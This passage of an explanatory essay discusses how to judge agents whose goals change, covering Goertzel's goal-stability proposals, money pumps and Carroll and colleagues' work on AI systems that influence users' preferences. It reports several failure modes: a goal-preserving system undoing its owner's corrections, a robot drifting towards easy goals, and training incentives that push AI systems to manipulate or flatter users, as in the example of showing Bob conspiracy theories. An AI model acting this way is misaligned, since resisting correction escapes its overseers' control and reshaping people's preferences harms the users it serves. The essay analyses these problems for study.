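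He designed an experiment to measure this but had not run it by July 2026, so his belief about OmegaClaw was still untested. Researchers would copy an agent into a sealed test environment, delete the statement of a goal, erase the memories that support it or cut its links to action, and record whether and how fast the goal returned. Plotting recovery time against damage would give the goal's "regenerative depth", the amount and kinds of damage it can survive. They would then test whether this measure also predicted recovery from kinds of damage left out of the plot. About a week later, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* described a wider plan for agents that improve themselves and noted that his team still lacked the set of tests needed to evaluate them.

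Under the theory, changes need not keep getting smaller, as long as the system has enough time to repair itself between them. Suppose each self-modification, together with any accidental damage, raises the reading by 3 points. If repair can lower the reading by up to 4 points before the next modification, the reading never exceeds 3. If repair can lower it by only 2, the reading rises by a point each time and eventually passes any limit, even though no single modification looks worse than the others. A checkpoint should therefore approve or refuse a change based on whether the system has recovered from the last one. Longer pauses for repair allow larger changes. An attacker could exploit this without touching the goal by depriving the repair process of computing time, so Goertzel wants the system to guarantee that process a minimum amount.

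A reader of the essay pointed out that the dial registers any movement away from the present goal, whether from damage or from a justified correction. A system with a mistaken goal would then undo its owner's attempts to correct that goal, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has reason to do. Goertzel gives an example of a justified change. At 18 he intended never to have children, and he now has five. A mechanism that measured only distance from his goals at 18 would have classified this as damage. The checkpoint can test whether a system is healthy enough to survive a change, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good.

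### Is a permanent metagoal a fixed standard?

A metagoal that never changes still fixes much less than AIXI's sum of rewards does. The sum ranks any two histories whose totals differ, while the first version of the metagoal only separates histories in which the changes of goal shrink from those in which they do not. Suppose the robot could reach, through permitted changes, either a long life spent mostly on floors or one spent mostly on windows. The metagoal doesn't favour either life, but the base goals do, and they may favour floors this year and windows the next. The robot can therefore reverse its preference between two complete histories, which AIXI cannot do.

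The other versions for goal stability have no permanent metagoal, but changes to the metagoal have to shrink, so if the method works, the metagoal eventually almost stops changing. To argue that the third version also settles down, Goertzel introduces a fixed "super-metric" that compares goals, metagoals and measures. Only the theorist uses it, much as someone who ranks policies needs a fixed rule that the agents may not share.

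Goertzel answers the question of permanence with a hybrid metagoal. The system would let its goals, metagoal and measure evolve at a moderate pace when it could do so reliably, and keep its goals stable when it was too uncertain. If it persistently failed to satisfy its base goals, it would accept the risk of faster change. If neither policy let it survive or grow, it could set both aside. He expects advanced systems to combine such rules flexibly, and thinks it is foolish to believe that people could strongly constrain their development.

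This avoids a permanent metagoal but gives up much of the protection that metagoals were meant to provide. The exception for unsatisfied goals is especially risky because it loosens the limits when a goal is hard to achieve, which may be when an owner most needs the system to persist. For example, a robot in a very untidy house could come to care less about cleanliness. Goertzel also suggests adding a metagoal of having one's goals satisfied to a reasonable degree, which would give the robot a reason to prefer goals that are easier to satisfy. The hedonistic chess agent similarly made its goal easy to satisfy by giving every position the maximum score. A limit on pace would slow the robot's move towards an undemanding goal but might not prevent it, because each step could be small enough to be allowed.

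## How to judge an agent whose goals change

A robot that drifts towards easy goals may do well by its latest goals and badly by its first. Its owner can still judge it by a fixed standard that it doesn't share, such as the number of clean floors. But that treats the robot only as a tool. Anyone who thinks a change of goals can be an improvement, as Wang and Goertzel do, also needs to know whether the agent has done well by its own goals, and the answer depends on which of those goals are used. The most serious objection to the alternatives to AIXI is that nothing may settle which to use. An agent that fails at one goal could then adopt another by which it has succeeded, and it would be unclear what counts as a mistake.

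### Paying to swap and swap back

Philosophers and economists often support the objection with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent at the time but together leave it worse off. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wants in the morning to see the musical *Hamilton* that evening, but by the afternoon prefers another show, *In the Heights*.

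Suppose this person, Ruth, already has a ticket for *In the Heights*. In the morning, *Hamilton* is worth £60 to her and *In the Heights* £50. By the afternoon, the values have reversed. A friend who has a *Hamilton* ticket charges £4 for each swap. Ruth pays £4 in the morning to get the *Hamilton* ticket and £4 in the afternoon to swap back. She ends up with the ticket she started with and £8 less.

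Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people can reverse their preferences like this without learning anything new. Suppose someone gives full weight to today's pleasures, a weight of 0.5 to tomorrow's and 0.45 to those of the day after. On Monday, a pleasure of 12 on Wednesday counts as 5.4 and a pleasure of 10 on Tuesday counts as 5, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday, the pleasure of 10 is immediate and the pleasure of 12 counts as only 6, so the person doesn't wait. Strotz proved that when the weights depend on how far away a pleasure is, people keep to their plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each further day. Shefrin (2025) explains that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean changes of mind like these, including procrastination.

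Strotz distinguished three ways to act. A naive planner doesn't notice the problem and keeps revising the plan. A planner who foresees the change can choose the best plan among those that the later self will carry out, or can bind the later self, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Ruth could bind herself by paying her friend another £3 to refuse to swap back.

| How Ruth plans | Final ticket | Total paid | Net value by morning standard | Net value by afternoon standard |
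|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | *In the Heights* | £8 | £42 | £52 |
| Around her later self | *In the Heights* | £0 | £50 | £60 |
| By binding herself | *Hamilton* | £7 | £53 | £43 |

If Ruth foresees that she will swap back, she knows that paying for *Hamilton* without binding herself would waste money, so she keeps her ticket. By both of her standards, keeping it is £8 better than the naive plan. A judge can therefore call the naive plan a mistake without deciding which standard is right. The same method can't settle whether she should have bound herself, because *Hamilton* is better by her morning standard and *In the Heights* is better by her afternoon one.

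Foresight saves Ruth, just as it helped the agent that expected a program to swap its payoffs. But a NARS robot that can't predict which goals it will derive can't plan around them. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities also explains why people don't bind themselves more often, since they will pay to keep their options open. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines plans that people don't revise, and finds that assuming such plans can reduce the risk of guaranteed losses.

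### What a money pump proves

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove exploitable flaws until they maximize a utility function. Other writers expect the same of advanced AI in general, because developers and competition will favour capable systems, and such systems won't accept trades that guarantee a loss. If they are right, agents that can't avoid Ruth's mistake should become rare.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the argument because it needs a money pump against every violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and nobody has found one for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk, however tiny, of a particular outcome. This may be unwise, but the agent isn't certain to lose, because paying may prevent the outcome.

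Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth the effort. A weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Even an agent with consistent preferences can lose money to fraud, threats or a trader who understands the market better, so it might do better to learn about markets than to remove every inconsistency. Democracies can also be successful while remaining exploitable. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z and a third Z to X, but many countries still choose to hold elections. Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation is likely to push advanced systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where exploitation is a serious danger.

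Pettigrew has a more basic reason for denying that exploitable agents are irrational, which he explains by comparing preferences with probabilities. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 percent confident that Andi is under six feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 in return for promising to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. They lose £15 if Andi's height is between five and six feet, and £5 otherwise.

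These probabilities are faulty because others would serve the person better on average across all the bets they might face, whatever Andi's height. But the proof measures every bet by the same utility function, and Ruth has no such common measure because her preferences change. If she had preferred *In the Heights* from the start, she would have avoided the loss. But on a day when her friend offered only one choice, in the morning, she would have chosen worse by her actual morning standard. A critic who calls her change of preference irrational must already have decided which standard counts. A money pump can therefore reveal bad planning, but it can't show that an agent's goals should stay the same.

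### Does every agent maximize something?

A defender of fixed standards may reply that Ruth had a fixed standard all along. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent has spent three pennies to end up with an apple again, but each trade may have got it what it wanted at the time, if it valued a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

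The same trick works for any behaviour. For an agent whose actions are not random, define a utility function over complete histories as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent takes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

If there are no limits on which utility functions are allowed, utility functions over whole histories, which Wyeth and Hutter use to generalize AIXI, can describe any agent whose goals change as a maximizer. Such a function can assign a utility of 1, the highest possible, to whatever the agent does.

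The claim that every agent maximizes something is therefore true but uninformative. A robot that cleans the floor and a robot that tips dirt onto it each maximize a different such function. Nobody can write down either function without first knowing what the robot will do, so the claim can't be used to predict behavior. It is also useless as a standard of success, because no agent could make a mistake and even Ruth's naive plan would count as perfect.

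Bales argues that the claim is informative only if we limit which utility functions we may attribute to an agent, for instance to simple ones. Suppose a robot has made 1,000 choices between two actions. A list of the choices takes 1,000 bits, and a utility function built from the list takes about as many. Now suppose someone finds a goal and a method of planning that together take only 200 bits to describe and reproduce all 1,000 choices. There are fewer than 2^201 descriptions of up to 200 bits, but 2^1000 possible series of choices, so a random series would almost certainly match none of the descriptions. The match is good evidence that the description has captured something real about the robot, and we can also use the description to predict the next choice.

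We have to limit the agent's beliefs too. Otherwise, we can always explain why a robot sweeps a spotless floor by supposing that it believes the floor is dirty. Bales acknowledges that choosing suitable limits requires knowing how the system works, so the claim no longer follows from rationality alone.

The same test applies to an agent whose goals seem to change. Suppose a robot cleans floors until the end of June and windows after that. The function "floors until the end of June, then windows" is short, and someone who proposed it in May would have predicted the switch. If the robot moves on to laundry in October and to boxing toys in December, the function needs a new clause each time and never predicts the next change. A description of how the robot forms its goals, such as Wang's rules for deriving them, might then be shorter and predict more. In that case, describing the robot with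 a fixed utility function would not help us understand it.

### The first, current and last goals

Another approach is to accept that an agent's standards change and look for a way to combine them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) do this for an AI system that serves a person in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person might be in, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses only one. A cognitive state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. Each reward function rates every event, including those that occur while the person is in another state.

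In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives each step without conspiracy theories a rating of 10 and each step with them −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to each step without them and 100 to each step with them. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over three steps are:

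| Reward function used | Never show them | Always show them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob's first state rates every step | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Current: each step is rated by Bob's state when it begins | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |
| Final: Bob's last state rates every step | 30 | 300 | Always |

Under the current reward function, the system accepts one very bad rating to get good ones later. With only two steps, converting Bob scores worse than doing nothing, with a total of 0 against 20. Under the final reward function, converting him scores better even with a single step, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100. Carroll and colleagues conclude that today's training methods give AI systems a reason to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly follows the current reward function. Training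 chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the final one, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a deterministic world with two cognitive states, where the person can move from the first to the second but not back. They prove that if the system can get a higher average rating after the change than without it, then over a long enough period, every policy that is best by the current reward function causes the change.

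The current reward function corresponds to the hedonistic chess agent, which makes its own goal easy to satisfy. The initial reward function corresponds to the realistic agent, which resists any change to its goal. So if a robot's goals can change, judging it by its current or final goals rewards it for making them easy to satisfy, while judging it by its initial goals penalizes any improvement in them.

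Carroll and colleagues show that judging a system by a person's initial reward function doesn't protect that person from influence. In one example, Derek wants to be a poet, even though he would be unhappy as one. Under his initial reward function, his AI assistant should encourage him to become one and keep him writing, no matter how much he comes to hate it. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system should keep him one.

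Scoring each step by the current reward function can even favor influencing a person who always prefers inaction. Suppose a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state, but 25 and 20 in another. Influence moves the person to the second state, and inaction moves them back. The person prefers inaction in both states. Starting from the first state, three steps of inaction total 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second policy scores higher only because the person rates both actions higher in the second state.

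No formula based only on these numbers can give the right answer in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She objects to the nudges while tired but approves of them once energized. The ratings and transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with the energized Diana and the natural Bob. The reason has to come from what exercise and conspiracy theories do to people, which the formal description leaves out.

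Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person approves of it afterwards. But if the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve only because of that change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a weakness in each. The most cautious one requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects those that can't be improved by one reward function without getting worse by another. This standard works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible reward functions rank staying undecided last, so the system may encourage either career. Ruth's naive plan fails a similar comparison because both of her standards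 rank it below keeping her ticket. But for Bob and for Diana, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer decides how to score complete histories, including the person's successive cognitive states, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward. A judge can therefore use a fixed standard that accounts for changing goals, but the mathematics doesn't determine which standard to choose.

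### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes to give every self a say. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility that self i gives to an outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The person then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U, using their present beliefs for the probabilities. In the blog post *Choosing for changing selves I*, he compares the reasons for including other selves to moral duties. A decision affects future selves, and past selves may have made sacrifices that benefit the present one.

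One of his examples is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values self-direction, and police work offers very little of it. But she expects that police work would change her values, and that she would then find it slightly more satisfying than she would find conservation work with her present values. Suppose conservation work is worth 7 to both her present and her future self, while police work is worth 3 to her present self and would be worth 7.5 to her future self.

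If only the future self counts, Aneri should join the police for a gain of 0.5. If both selves count equally, she should choose conservation, which scores higher than police work's 5.25. Police work wins only if her present self has less than a ninth of the weight. Pettigrew's method therefore doesn't let a slightly more contented future self override all her other selves, as happens when only the final reward function counts. A large enough benefit to the future self could still outweigh her present self's preference.

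The method assumes that the utilities of different selves are on a common scale. Strotz recognized this difficulty when he compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate and one brother dies each year, starting with the eldest. Each new head of the family would divide the money differently, and an outsider who wanted to rank the divisions would have to compare one brother's satisfaction with another's. In Aneri's case, if her future self used larger numbers for everything, police work could score higher without being any more satisfying. Pettigrew considers several ways to put the utilities on one scale.

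His result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In another example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and expects to grow fonder of whichever temperament seems likelier. If the outcome is simply "becoming a parent", adopting is worth 2 and not adopting 1. If the outcomes specify the child's temperament, the value of adopting falls to 0 when all the selves have equal weight. The calculation then combines the utilities of future selves with the person's present beliefs, even though those selves would have new beliefs as well as new preferences. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. This gives a definite result, but it requires a person to know in advance everything they might come to value.

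The main objection is that rationality does not determine the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If each self scores its favourite option 10 and the other 2, the weighted total favours charity when his present self has more than half the weight and the portraits when it has less. Pettigrew's theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it allows either choice.

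Pettigrew does suggest what makes some weights more reasonable than others. People may give more weight to selves that share more of their present memories and values, which favours charity in Fernando's case. Burri replies with the reverse case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later, more generous self. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, because anyone may add the rule that morally better values deserve more weight. But then a moral judgement decides the case before the formula is applied. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any other work in decision theory could give much more practical guidance.

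The weights also bring back the money pump. If Aneri always gives the most weight to her present self, the weights shift as she ages, and so do her choices. Early in her police training, she would pay for a future with more independence at work. Once the job has changed her, she would pay to exchange it for one with less. Permanent equal weights would prevent this, because she would always rank whole lives by the same rule. But she would have to give a self fifty years away, with whom she may share few memories or values, as much weight as her present self. Pettigrew thinks this would alienate people from their own decisions. He prefers to let the weights shift, and accepts that someone who knew how Aneri's values would change could make money from her.
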